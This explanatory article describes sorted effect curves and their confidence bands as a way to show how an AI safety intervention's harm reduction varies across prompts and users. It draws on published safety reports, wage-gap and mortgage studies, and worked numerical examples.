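# Sorted effect curves for reporting how an AI safety intervention works across prompts and users

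## What does a single average harm reduction leave out?

A sorted effect curve is a graph of how much an intervention changes an outcome across a population, ordered from the members it helps least to those it helps most. The econometricians Victor Chernozhukov, Iván Fernández-Val and Ye Luo introduced it in 2018 for cases where the same cause affects some people a lot and others hardly at all. Developers of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may face such a case whenever they change a model to make it safer, but they usually publish little more than the average improvement. No published study appears to have drawn a sorted effect curve for such a change, so we don't yet know how well the method would work there.

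### Interventions, harmful outcomes and units

A safety intervention is a change that a developer makes to a model, or to the software around it, to reduce harmful responses. In fine-tuning, the developer trains a finished model further on chosen examples, which changes the model and can shift its response to any prompt. A filter blocks some of the model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage filter against hacking. A small detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a second language model, which helps determine whether to block the conversation. Developers also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

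Whether a response counts as harmful depends on the grader, who may be a clinician or another language model. Graders have to make judgment calls. In conversations about suicide, for example, Anthropic notes that the user's intention is often ambiguous and the right answer is not always clear. In the clinical reviews behind OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), experts agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. Developers also use different standards for what counts as a failure. In one test, Anthropic counted many responses about illegal drugs as failures because they contained procedural detail, even though they discouraged drug use.

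The unit whose risk an analyst measures can be a prompt or a user, and the choice changes the result. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The gap can be much wider for the effect of an intervention. Suppose a developer halves the chance of a harmful response on every prompt, from 2% to 1%. The effect per prompt is then the same for everyone, but the effect per user depends on how many prompts they send. For someone who sends one prompt, the risk falls by one percentage point. For someone who sends 50, the risk of getting at least one harmful response falls by 24 points, from 63.6% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) to 39.5% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming that the responses are independent. For someone who sends 200, it falls by only 12 points, because they are likely to get a harmful response in either case.

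### Baseline risk, effects and intervals

Suppose a developer puts 1,000 prompts to a model without an intervention and gets 200 harmful responses, then puts another 1,000 of the same sort to the model with the intervention and gets 120. The *baseline risk*, the probability of a harmful outcome without the intervention, is 0.20. The effect is the *harm reduction*:

harm reduction = probability of a harmful outcome without the intervention − probability with it

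The harm reduction here is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. A positive number means the intervention helps, and a negative number means it makes things worse. If the second run had produced 230 harmful responses, the harm reduction would have been −0.03.

The 0.08 is an *average effect* because it covers all the prompts together. A *conditional effect* is the average harm reduction among units that share recorded characteristics. For example, the conditional effect for prompts in Hindi about self-harm might be only 0.03.

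Another sample of 2,000 prompts would give a slightly different average, and a *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. For these counts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.11. If an analyst repeated the whole exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. The interval doesn't measure how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt, and that variation can be very large even when the interval is narrow.

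Developers often prefer a relative figure, the harm reduction divided by the baseline risk. In this example, it is 0.08 / 0.20, or 40%.

### What OpenAI's percentages are percentages of

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT's default model had cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. This is the relative fall in the share of responses that did not fully comply with OpenAI's written guides to good behavior, so a mild lapse counts the same as a dangerous one. The 65% and 80% come from real user traffic and compare the update with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had released on August 15. For self-harm, the figure reflects the combined effect of the new model and additional safeguards.

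OpenAI also published two sets of results for the same three domains. Clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, and an automated grader scored more than 1,000 difficult conversations per domain. The last column below shows the automated scores converted into harm reductions.

| Domain | Fall in undesired responses, real traffic | Fall according to clinicians (responses reviewed) | Compliant on automated test, before and after | Harm reduction on automated test |
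|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677) | 27% → 92% | 0.65 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630) | 77% → 91% | 0.14 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% (507) | 50% → 97% | 0.47 |

The first two rows have the same 65% fall in undesired responses in real traffic but very different harm reductions on the test, mostly because the old model already handled 77% of the self-harm conversations as OpenAI wanted. Nobody outside the company can convert the 65% into a harm reduction for real traffic, because OpenAI did not publish the rate of undesired responses before the update. A 65% fall is a harm reduction of 0.13 if the baseline risk was 0.20, and of 0.0065 if it was 0.01. The announcement includes a breakdown by domain, sample sizes for the clinical reviews and a range for agreement between experts, but no confidence intervals and no breakdown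 within a domain by type of prompt or user.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an intervention that gave the model short notes about worrying things a user had written in earlier conversations and trained it to use them. OpenAI reported that safe-response performance improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These percentages are gains in how often the model gave the intended safe response on deliberately hard internal tests. They don't measure reductions in harm or performance in ordinary traffic.

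It is also unclear whether the 52% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If it is relative, the harm reduction is 0.52 times the old rate of safe responses, which gives 0.10 if that rate was 20% and 0.31 if it was 60%. If it is in points, the harm reduction is 0.52. OpenAI gave no starting rates, sample sizes or intervals to settle this. For risk that emerges within one long conversation, it reported gains of 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others, the reverse of the order in the first pair of figures. Which kind of case the update helped more therefore depends on whether the warning signs appeared in the same conversation or an earlier one.

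### What fuller reports have added

Developers publish more detail in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day as the October announcement, gives before-and-after scores for 13 categories of harmful content. The unweighted average harm reduction is 0.13, and only mental health (0.65) and emotional reliance (0.47) exceed it. The median is 0.05, and extremism gets slightly worse (−0.008).

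It is unclear whether the extremism result is real, because the addendum gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. OpenAI scored the same two models again in November 2025, and this time the extremism score improved by 0.056. The gain on prompts that signal an intention to self-harm fell from 0.059 to zero, while the gain in mental health was large both times. Small differences between categories are therefore hard to trust without some measure of uncertainty.

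Another reason for caution is that OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If an analyst picks prompts partly because the old model happened to fail on them, the old model's score will be too low, and a rerun will show some improvement even if nothing has changed. The baseline risk on hard prompts is also far higher than in everyday use. For harassment, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of responses to the hard prompts broke the policy. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last response in a broadly representative sample of past conversations, it estimated that a grader would flag about 0.056% of turns.

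Some later cards report uncertainty better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) puts an asterisk on each category where the change from the previous model is significant under an exact McNemar test. This test uses only the prompts on which the two models received different verdicts. Scores for gore and sexual content got significantly worse, with harm reductions of −0.164 and −0.051. The score for hate fell by 0.077, more than the score for sexual content, but has no asterisk, which can happen when a category contains fewer prompts. However, these comparisons are between whole models, which differ in many ways.

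Anthropic came closer to isolating an intervention in September 2026. It tested the same model with no system prompt and then with the one it uses on its consumer site, and reported a margin of error for most scores. On single harmful requests, pooled over 16 policy areas and seven languages, the rate of harmless responses rose from 94.67% (± 0.73) to 99.53% (± 0.08), a harm reduction of just under 5 points. For suicide and self-harm, the harmless rate on single messages rose by less than a point, from 99.30% to 100%, but the share of long simulated conversations that the model handled appropriately throughout rose by 34 points, from 60% (± 14) to 94% (± 7). If the two margins are treated as independent, the margin on that 34-point gain is roughly ± 16, so the gain is imprecise but clearly large. Single messages and conversations were graded by different standards, which accounts for some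 of the contrast, but probably not for a gap of this size. Anthropic also reported that, with the system prompt, the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from none.

Users get less attention than prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for people under 18 in six categories, and the new model did better than its predecessor in all six. The card also gives 95% intervals for its tests of resistance to adversarial prompts. On prompts about hacking, for example, the model's defenses succeeded 91.5% of the time, with an interval from 88.4% to 94.4%.

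These breakdowns are still averages over groups the developer chose in advance. If the prompts an intervention fails to help are scattered across several categories, or make up a small part of one, a table by category will not show them.

### Two interventions with the same average

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 prompts, each with a baseline risk of 0.30, and two candidate interventions. Intervention A lowers the risk by the same amount on every prompt. Intervention B is a round of fine-tuning that makes the model gentler and more supportive. It greatly lowers the risk on 500 prompts and changes nothing on 400. In the remaining 100, the user describes a delusion, and the gentler model tends to agree with the delusion.

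| Prompts | Baseline risk | Risk with A | Risk with B | Harm reduction, A | Harm reduction, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| All 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Interventions A and B both reduce the expected number of harmful responses from 300 to 200. If the observed counts match these expectations, the usual calculation gives both the same 95% interval for the average reduction, about 0.06 to 0.14. More data would narrow the interval but not distinguish A from B. With 100,000 prompts, the interval for both would be about 0.096 to 0.104.

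The average may be all a developer needs to decide whether to release a change to everybody. But A and B call for different next steps, because only B has a group of prompts to fix. If the developer could recognize those 100 prompts and send them to the old model, the average harm reduction would rise from 0.10 to 0.125 and no prompt would be worse off than before.

A developer who has only the figure of 0.10 can't tell which of these situations it is in. It doesn't know how much the intervention helps the tenth of prompts it helps least, whether that amount is above zero, or what those prompts have in common, such as a language, a subject or the length of the conversation. It also doesn't know whether the prompts with the highest baseline risk gain the most or the improvement goes mainly to prompts that were already nearly safe. If some prompts got worse, they might come from many users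 or from a few who meet the problem every day. Any answers to these questions will have limited precision, because 1,000 prompts are enough to estimate even the average only to within about four points.

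## What is a sorted effect curve, and how is one computed?

To draw a sorted effect curve, an analyst needs to know how much an intervention helps each kind of unit and how common each kind is. Let x stand for a unit's recorded characteristics. If the unit is a prompt, x might hold its language, its subject and the number of earlier messages in the conversation. The *effect function* Δ(x) gives the conditional effect for units with characteristics x:

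Δ(x) = probability of harm without the intervention, given x − probability of harm with it, given x

The *population weights* μ are the shares of the population with each value of x. The analyst chooses the population, which might be all the prompts a chatbot receives in a month or only those in Hindi. The same effect function can give a different curve for each population.

Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Luo (2018), in *The Sorted Effects Method*, define the sorted effect at u, a number between 0 and 1, as the u-th quantile of Δ(x) under the weights μ:

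Δ*(u) = the smallest number δ such that at least a share u of the population has Δ(x) ≤ δ

For example, if Δ*(0.1) is 0.02, at least a tenth of the units have a conditional effect of 2 percentage points or less. The curve plots Δ*(u) against u, with the least-helped units on the left, so it never slopes downward.

The same definition works for other outcomes, such as wages, and for comparisons that aren't causal. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore use the term *predictive effects* for differences between two predictions. If a developer randomly chooses which prompts receive the intervention, the difference is also a causal effect.

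### A curve for four groups of prompts

Suppose a developer divides its prompts into four groups and knows the probability of a harmful response in each. (A less-resourced language is one with relatively little text for training models.)

| Group of prompts | Share of prompts | Harm without | Harm with | Harm reduction, in points | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain requests | 40% | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
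| B: indirect requests | 30% | 20% | 8% | 12 | 3.6 |
| C: long conversations | 20% | 50% | 15% | 35 | 7.0 |
| D: requests in a less-resourced language | 10% | 30% | 40% | −10 | −1.0 |
| All prompts | 100% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 9.6 | 9.6 |

The intervention prevents about half of all harmful responses, but the median effect is zero, and it makes harmful responses more likely for a tenth of the prompts.

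The curve for these prompts is a staircase. Its height is −10 points up to the 10th percentile, 0 from there to the 50th, 12 from the 50th to the 80th, and 35 from the 80th to the end. A horizontal line at the average, 9.6, crosses the curve only at the 50th percentile jump, because no group has an effect of 9.6. The area under the curve, counting the part below zero as negative, equals the average. Group C accounts for 7.0 of the 9.6 points, although it has only a fifth of the prompts.

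The median is zero because exactly half of the prompts, groups D and A, have an effect of zero or less. If group A had 39% of the prompts and group B had 31%, the median would be 12. A single percentile can mislead when it is close to a jump in the curve, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve.

An analyst can also read the curve in reverse, by choosing an effect and finding the share of prompts at or below it. In this example, the share is 10% for an effect of −10, 50% for 0 and 80% for 12. *Nonparametric inference for sublevel-set probabilities of conditional average treatment effect functions* (Munch and Gerds, 2026) plots this share directly, so its graph is the sorted effect curve with the axes swapped. The paper's preliminary analysis of a trial of liraglutide, a diabetes drug, found a positive average effect but estimated that about 35% of the patients could not expect to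 benefit.

Real curves often have no clear steps. When Munch and Gerds simulated a treatment whose effect depended on a characteristic with only two values, their graph had a plateau between two groups. When the effect depended on a characteristic that varied continuously, the graph was a smooth line. When it depended on both, the plateau was partly smoothed out. Munch and Gerds stress that the graph depends on which characteristics the analyst uses, since these determine which units count as alike.

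The curve can also help with rationing. If the intervention is an expensive filter and the developer can afford to run it on only 20% of prompts, the developer should pick the prompts above the 80th percentile. These are all in group C, and filtering only them would keep 7.0 of the 9.6 points. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a 2012 result by the economists Debopam Bhattacharya and Pascaline Dupas, who showed that under some conditions the best way to spend a limited budget is to use a cutoff of this kind.

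### From test results to a curve

In practice the analyst has to estimate Δ(x) from graded responses, some with the intervention and some without. The computation has five steps:

1. Fit a regression model that predicts whether a response is harmful. Its inputs are the unit's characteristics, an indicator for the intervention, and the products of the indicator and the characteristics. These products are *interactions*, and they allow the effect to differ between units.
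2. Use the fitted model to predict each unit's probability of harm twice, once without the intervention and once with it, leaving the unit's characteristics as they are.
3. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
4. Sort the differences from lowest to highest, counting each unit according to its population weight.
5. Plot the sorted differences against their percentile.

Take a test set of 1,000 prompts in the proportions of the running example, and suppose the observed rates of harm match the table. Let B, C and D equal 1 for a prompt in that group and 0 otherwise, and let T equal 1 when the intervention is on. Group A is the reference group, for which B, C and D are all 0. A linear regression with interactions then gives:

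probability of harm = 0.01 + 0.19B + 0.49C + 0.29D − 0.12TB − 0.35TC + 0.10TD

For a prompt in group D, the prediction is 0.01 + 0.29 = 0.30 without the intervention and 0.01 + 0.29 + 0.10 = 0.40 with it, so the difference is −0.10. The sorted list has 100 prompts at −0.10, 400 at 0, 300 at 0.12 and 200 at 0.35. The 250th prompt has an effect of 0, and the 900th has an effect of 0.35.

If the analyst leaves out the interactions, the linear model has only one coefficient for the intervention, so it gives every prompt the same effect of 9.6 points. The curve is then a flat line, even though the data contain four different effects.

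With only four groups, the regression reproduces the table, and the analyst could have subtracted the rates by hand. A model becomes useful when there are many characteristics. Twenty languages, 15 subjects and 10 conversation lengths make 3,000 combinations, and most test sets would have few or no prompts for many of them. The model estimates the effects for these combinations by assuming a pattern, for instance that the effects of language and subject add up. If the pattern is wrong, the curve can be wrong too. Munch and Gerds raise this objection to the models that Chernozhukov and colleagues use, because the choice of interactions and mathematical form limits how much the effects can vary, and in what way. They prefer more flexible machine-learning methods.

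*SortedEffects* (Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) describes an R package that carries out the whole computation. The units in the plot need not be the same as the units in the regression. If an analyst asks for the curve of a subgroup, the package still fits the model to the full sample and uses the subgroup only for the weights μ. A developer could draw a curve for prompts in Hindi while estimating the effect of conversation length from prompts in every language. To get confidence bands, the package repeats the calculation on many resampled or reweighted copies of the data. The current version, *SortedEffects* 2.0 (Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026), came out in November.

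### Why a logit gives unequal effects without interactions

A linear regression can predict a probability below 0 or above 1. For yes-or-no outcomes such as harm, analysts often use a *logit* model instead, which keeps every prediction between the two. Without interactions, it has the form:

probability of harm = Λ(a + bT + c·w), where Λ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

Here w stands for the unit's characteristics other than the intervention, and a, b and c are coefficients that the regression estimates. The harm reduction is the difference between two predictions:

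Δ(w) = Λ(a + c·w) − Λ(a + b + c·w)

The harm reduction varies across units even though the coefficient b is the same for all of them. The function Λ is S-shaped, steepest where the probability is 50% and almost flat near 0 and 100%, so the same shift b changes the probability much more in the middle than at the ends. If b is −1, a baseline risk of 1% falls by 0.6 percentage points, a risk of 20% by 11.6, a risk of 50% by 23.1 and a risk of 95% by 7.5.

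A logit without interactions therefore gives a rising curve whenever baseline risk differs between units. This may be a fair description of an intervention that works equally well everywhere on the model's own scale, and it is often more plausible than a constant reduction in points, which is impossible for a prompt whose risk is already 1%. But the model can also go badly wrong. Fitted to the running example, with the same mix of prompts with and without the intervention, it gives b ≈ −0.93 and these harm reductions:

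| Group | True harm reduction, in points | Logit without interactions |
|---|---|---|
| A: plain requests | 0 | 0.9 |
| B: indirect requests | 12 | 10.7 |
| C: long conversations | 35 | 19.9 |
| D: less-resourced language | −10 | 20.7 |
| Average | 9.6 | 9.6 |

The average is exactly right, but the model puts group D, the only group the intervention harms, at the top of the curve. Because the model has only one b, every group's estimated effect has the same sign, and the effects are largest for the groups whose risk is closest to 50%. More data would not fix this, but adding interactions between the intervention and the groups would, because the logit could then reproduce all eight rates in the running example.

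### Wage gaps and mortgage denials

The main application in the 2018 paper is to the gap between women's and men's wages in the United States. Chernozhukov and colleagues used a government survey from March 2015 and kept 32,523 white, non-Hispanic, full-time workers aged 25 to 64. They predicted each woman's wage twice, once as a woman and once as a man with the same marital status, education, experience, region, occupation and industry. The population weights came from the women only, so the curve describes how the gap varies among women.

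On average, women earned about 20% less than comparable men. The curve ran from women who earned about 40% less to women who earned about 6.5% more, though the paper gives this range with opposite signs in its introduction and its results. These percentages are differences in the logarithm of wages, which exaggerate large gaps. For example, a log difference of 0.40 means a wage about 33% lower. In a second model, the gap could also depend on how well a worker was paid relative to others with the same characteristics, and the range widened to between 54% less and 14% more.

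The regression behind the wage curve had 332 coefficients because it let the return to every characteristic differ between women and men. Nobody could see the pattern by reading them one by one, but the curve shows it in a single graph. Separate curves for married and never-married women showed that much of the variation remained within each group, and an average for each group would have missed most of it. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that, between the 2nd and 98th percentiles, the gap ranged from 60% less than comparable men to no difference for married women, and from 40% less to 20% more for never-married women.

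The second example uses 2,380 mortgage applications in Boston in 1990. Banks turned down 28% of Black applicants and 9% of white applicants, a raw difference of 19 points. After accounting for debts, credit history and other characteristics, Chen and colleagues estimated that being Black raised the probability of denial by 5.1 points on average, with a 90% interval from 2.1 to 8.1. The sorted effects ranged from about 0 to 14 points. These estimates are corrected for small-sample bias. The original analysis gave an average of 5.3 points and a range from 0 to 15.

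The mortgage curve is weaker evidence of unequal effects than the wage curve, because it comes from a logit without interactions. All its variation comes from the shape of the function Λ and differences in applicants' baseline risk of denial. An applicant with good credit and little debt had a low risk of denial, so in the model race could have only a small effect on that risk. The curve also could not have crossed zero. Race may well have mattered most for applicants with weaker finances, but the analysis assumed much of this pattern and did not test it against a model with interactions.

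### The difference from a quantile treatment effect

Economists and statisticians use a measure with a similar name, the *quantile treatment effect*. To compute it, an analyst takes a percentile of the outcomes with a treatment and subtracts the same percentile of the outcomes without it. Athey and Imbens (2016) explain in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* that the result is generally not the same as that percentile of the individual treatment effects.

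The lecture notes *Quantile Treatment Effects* give an example of five students who would score 95, 85, 75, 65 and 55 in an exam without tutoring and, in the same order, 65, 95, 75, 55 and 85 with it. The two sets of scores are identical once sorted, so the quantile treatment effect is zero at every percentile. Yet tutoring changes four of the five students' scores, two of them by 30 points.

Something similar happens in the running example. Here an analyst ranks the prompts by their risk without the intervention, ranks them again by their risk with it, and subtracts at each percentile:

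| Percentile | Risk without | Risk with | Difference between percentiles | Sorted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1% | 1% | 0 | −10 |
| 10 to 40 | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 40 to 50 | 20% | 8% | 12 | 0 |
| 50 to 70 | 20% | 8% | 12 | 12 |
| 70 to 80 | 30% | 15% | 15 | 12 |
| 80 to 90 | 50% | 15% | 35 | 35 |
| 90 to 100 | 50% | 40% | 10 | 35 |

The last two columns both average 9.6 points, but the difference between percentiles is never negative, so it doesn't show that some prompts got worse. The riskiest tenth of prompts came from group C without the intervention and from group D with it. The last row therefore compares group C's 50% risk without the intervention to group D's 40% risk with it, which looks like an improvement even though group D's risk rose from 30%.

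For single responses, which are either harmful or harmless, quantile treatment effects give no information beyond the average effect. If 19.4% of responses are harmful without the intervention and 9.8% with it, the two ranked lists differ only between the 80.6th and 90.2nd percentiles, and the width of that range is the average effect, 9.6 percentage points.

The measure is more informative for outcomes such as earnings, but it is easy to misread. *Quantile Treatment Effects in R* (Callaway, 2026) analyzes a randomized trial of job training that raised average yearly earnings by about $1,794. The estimated effect was zero at the 10th percentile and about $2,856 at the 90th, though the second estimate is very imprecise. Reading $2,856 as the gain for people who would have earned most without training requires assuming that training left everyone's earnings rank unchanged.

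Athey and Imbens still think quantile treatment effects are often the better choice. Percentiles of individual effects can't be estimated even from a large experiment, because we observe the distributions of outcomes with and without the treatment, but not both outcomes for the same unit. And a policymaker who must give everyone the same treatment needs only those two distributions. A sorted effect curve avoids the first problem by sorting conditional effects, which can be estimated from an experiment, but it therefore leaves out any variation in effects among units with the same characteristics.

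The second argument has some force for a developer that must either release a change to everyone or drop it. It might care most about how many prompts have a high risk, and in the running example the share with a risk of at least 30% falls from 30% to 10%. But a developer that can retrain the model on the less-resourced language, or switch the intervention off for that language, needs to know that the risk rose on those prompts.

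## How are the confidence bands built, and when do they fail?

A sorted effect curve is an estimate, so a second test on fresh prompts would give a somewhat different curve. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore draw a *uniform band* around it, which contains the whole true curve with a stated probability, usually 90%. A *pointwise interval* is narrower, but its 90% probability applies only to a single percentile that the analyst chose in advance.

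### Why 97 intervals do not make a band

The mortgage analysis by Chen and colleagues gives both kinds side by side. They estimated the effect of being Black on the probability of denial at 97 percentiles, from the 2nd to the 98th. Here are four of them, in percentage points:

| Percentile | Estimated effect | 90% pointwise interval | 90% uniform band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1.1 | 0.3 to 1.8 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
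| 5th | 1.4 | 0.4 to 2.3 | 0.2 to 2.5 |
| 10th | 1.8 | 0.6 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 3.2 |
| 16th | 2.1 | 0.7 to 3.5 | 0.4 to 3.8 |

Each pointwise interval misses the true value in 10% of samples, so on average about 10 of the 97 intervals miss. The misses are far from independent, because every percentile comes from the same fitted model. If the coefficient on race comes out too high, the whole curve is too high, so the misses tend to happen together. If they were independent, all 97 intervals would be right in only about one sample in 27,000.

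The uniform band therefore needs to be only a little wider than the pointwise intervals. A pointwise interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the printed bounds imply that the uniform band extends about 2.0. If the 97 errors were independent, the band would have to extend about 3.3.

The uniform band's extra width protects against false alarms when a reader searches the whole curve for an effect. Suppose a developer finds that the pointwise interval is below zero at the 7th percentile and concludes that the intervention harms those prompts. The developer had 97 chances to find such an interval, so the risk of a false alarm is higher than the interval's nominal error rate. With a valid uniform band, the chance of a false alarm anywhere on the curve is at most 10%.

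### The bootstrap, step by step

The analyst gets the multiplier of 2.0 from a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeated sampling by reweighting the data already collected. The procedure of Chernozhukov and colleagues works like this:

1. Give every unit a random weight. One way is to draw a new sample of the same size with replacement and count how often each unit appears.
2. Refit the regression with these weights, recompute every unit's effect and sort the effects again, using the same weights for the population. The result is one bootstrap curve.
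3. Repeat this many times. In the experience of Chernozhukov and colleagues, 500 draws are enough, and 500 is also the default in the R package.
4. At each percentile, compute a standard error from the spread of the bootstrap curves. This is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their deviations from the original estimate, divided by 1.349, the same distance in a standard normal distribution.
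5. For each bootstrap curve, divide its deviation at every percentile by the standard error there, ignore the sign, and record the largest result.
6. Take the 90th percentile of the recorded numbers as the multiplier. The band is the estimate plus or minus the multiplier times the standard error.

For example, suppose the standard errors at three percentiles are 2, 1 and 3 points, and one bootstrap curve differs from the estimate by 3, −0.5 and 3.6 points. The absolute standardized deviations are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.2, so the analyst records the largest, 1.5. If 450 of the 500 recorded numbers are 2.3 or less, the multiplier is 2.3 and the band extends 4.6, 2.3 and 6.9 points on either side of the estimates.

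The curve also needs a correction for bias, because sorting exaggerates differences. The units with the lowest estimated effects are partly those whose estimates happened to come out too low, so the left end of the curve tends to be too low and the right end too high. The bootstrap curves go through the same sorting again, which exaggerates the differences further, and the analyst can use the extra exaggeration to estimate the original one:

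corrected estimate = 2 × estimate − average of the bootstrap curves

If the estimate at the 5th percentile is −4 points and the bootstrap curves average −5, the corrected estimate is −3.

The last step is to sort the values along each edge of the band from lowest to highest, because the true curve never slopes downward but the computed edges sometimes do. An earlier paper by Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Alfred Galichon showed that this sorting narrows the band and improves its coverage.

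### What the theorem rests on

The justification for all this is a theorem about sorting. Chernozhukov and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the sorted curve responds smoothly to small changes in the effects and in the population. In large samples, the error in the curve at a given percentile is then approximately:

error in the curve ≈ average error in the estimated effects of the units at that percentile − (error in the estimated share of units at or below that effect) / f

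f is the density of effects, the share of the population per point of effect. If 2% of units fall within each one-point range, overestimating the share of units below a given effect by 1 percentage point lowers the curve by half a point. Averages and shares are roughly normal in large samples, so the error in the curve is too. The bootstrap reproduces both terms, so its multiplier is right.

The formula also shows why the analyst has to leave out the extreme percentiles. Few units have effects that far out, so f is close to zero and a tiny error in the share moves the curve a long way. This restriction is awkward for safety work because a band from the 2nd to the 98th percentile gives no information about the 2% of prompts that an intervention helps least.

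The theorem also requires the effect to vary smoothly with the units' characteristics and to be nowhere *locally flat*, which means that from any point a small change in some characteristic changes the effect. The estimated effects must also be approximately normal around the true ones, which they won't be if the regression has the wrong form. Some machine-learning methods, however, give valid intervals without a correct model of the effects. The bootstrap also can't reveal an error that is the same in every copy of the data, such as a grader's blind spot.

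Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that their results "do not apply" in cases of flatness. They strongly recommend that analysts check for problems by simulation, using artificial data that mimic the application. If the band fails in the simulation, the conditions don't hold, but success is reassuring only about cases like the simulated one.

### How the bands did in simulations

Chernozhukov and colleagues followed their own advice for the wage gap by taking their fitted model as the truth, generating 500 artificial sets of wages from it and computing a 90% band for each. The band contained the whole true curve only 80% of the time without the bias correction and 98% of the time with it, so the corrected band was wider than necessary. They suggest the extra width may arise because they kept the workers' characteristics fixed across the artificial samples, which the bootstrap doesn't take into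 account.

The bias correction is therefore essential even with tens of thousands of units, at least for a model with hundreds of coefficients. The simulation is also a favorable test, because the fitted model had the correct form.

Another simulation tested a mild violation of the flatness condition. The effect was x³ − 3x, which is level only at x = −1 and x = 1, and each sample had 601 units. At the percentiles corresponding to those points, the bootstrap's 95% pointwise intervals covered the truth in almost 96% of samples, so a few isolated level points may do little harm. But safety data are likely to contain effects that stay level over a whole range of x, which the simulation didn't test.

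### Topics, languages and other discrete features

The main theorem assumes that every characteristic is continuous, which rules out features such as topic and language. A supplement to the paper extends the theorem to a mixture of discrete and continuous characteristics. There must be finitely many combinations of the discrete ones, and within each combination the effect must vary smoothly, without flat areas, as at least one continuous characteristic changes. A developer could use topic and language if it also recorded a continuous characteristic, such as a numerical score for how dangerous the prompt looks, and if the effect changed with that score for every combination of topic and language.

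A characteristic with many values may be continuous enough in practice. Years of potential experience was the only non-categorical characteristic in the main wage model, and the corrected band still did well in the simulation.

If all the characteristics are discrete, as in the example with four groups of prompts, the true curve is a staircase and the theorem doesn't apply. The problem is worst at the jumps, and the true median effect in the example, 0, is right next to the jump to 12 points. In a random sample of 1,000 prompts, the combined share of groups D and A has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and is about as likely to be above 50% as below. The estimated median is therefore close to 0 in about half of all samples and close to 12 in the other half, so its distribution isn't normal.

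A staircase with a few clearly different steps causes no problems away from the jumps, because the height of each step is one group's estimated effect and an ordinary interval works for it. With four independent groups, intervals of 2.23 standard errors on either side cover all four true effects at once with 90% probability. A developer with only a few groups can publish these intervals and the group shares without using the theory of sorted effects.

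### What goes wrong when many effects are zero

An intervention can't reduce the risk on a prompt that the model already handles safely, and in ordinary use most prompts are like this. OpenAI estimates a rate of 0.056% for harassment in GPT-5.5's ordinary turns. At most 5.6% of turns can then have a baseline risk of 1% or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. On the remaining 94% or more, no intervention could reduce harm by even one percentage point. Unless the intervention makes some of these turns worse, nearly the whole curve is flat and close to zero. The flat stretch should be shorter for sets of deliberately hard prompts, but group A in the four-group example still covers 40% of the prompts.

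To see what this does to the estimated curve, suppose the developer splits group A into 20 equally common kinds of plain request, all with a true effect of zero. The developer estimates each effect separately, with independent, roughly normal errors and a standard error of 1 point. At a risk of 1%, this takes about 200 prompts with the intervention and 200 without for each kind.

After sorting, the lowest of the 20 estimates is −1.9 points on average and the highest is +1.9. Part of the curve that should be flat therefore slopes upward, and its left end looks like a group of prompts that the intervention made worse. The lowest estimate also varies little between samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Even an interval based on this true variation would typically run from −2.7 to −1.0, which excludes zero. Using four times as many prompts would halve all these numbers, but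 the interval would still exclude zero.

The bias correction removes less than half of the bias. The bootstrap adds more noise to estimates that are already too spread out, so the lowest value in the bootstrap curves averages −2.6. The corrected estimate is therefore 2 × (−1.9) + 2.6, or about −1.1.

Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, explain why the bootstrap can't fix this. They proved that when the underlying estimates are approximately normal, the standard bootstrap works for a quantity computed from them if and only if that quantity is fully differentiable, meaning that it responds linearly to small errors. The lower of two equal effects doesn't respond linearly, because it falls when either estimate falls but doesn't rise unless both do. The bootstrap doesn't reproduce this kink because it starts from the estimates, which are almost never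 exactly equal.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the same problem in experiments that pick the best of several treatments. The standard bootstrap works when the treatments' means differ but fails when they are equal.

The bands can be unreliable even when the effects aren't exactly zero. A logit without interactions never gives a perfectly flat curve, but if the true effects differ by much less than their standard errors, sorting them still mostly sorts noise. Chernozhukov and colleagues leave a method that remains valid for nearly flat curves to future work.

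### Checking first whether the effects vary

A sorted effect curve is completely flat when every unit has the same effect. The theory behind the uniform band fails in this case, so an analyst can't reliably detect it by checking whether a horizontal line fits inside the band. *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes* (2016) uses this check, but for quantile treatment effects.

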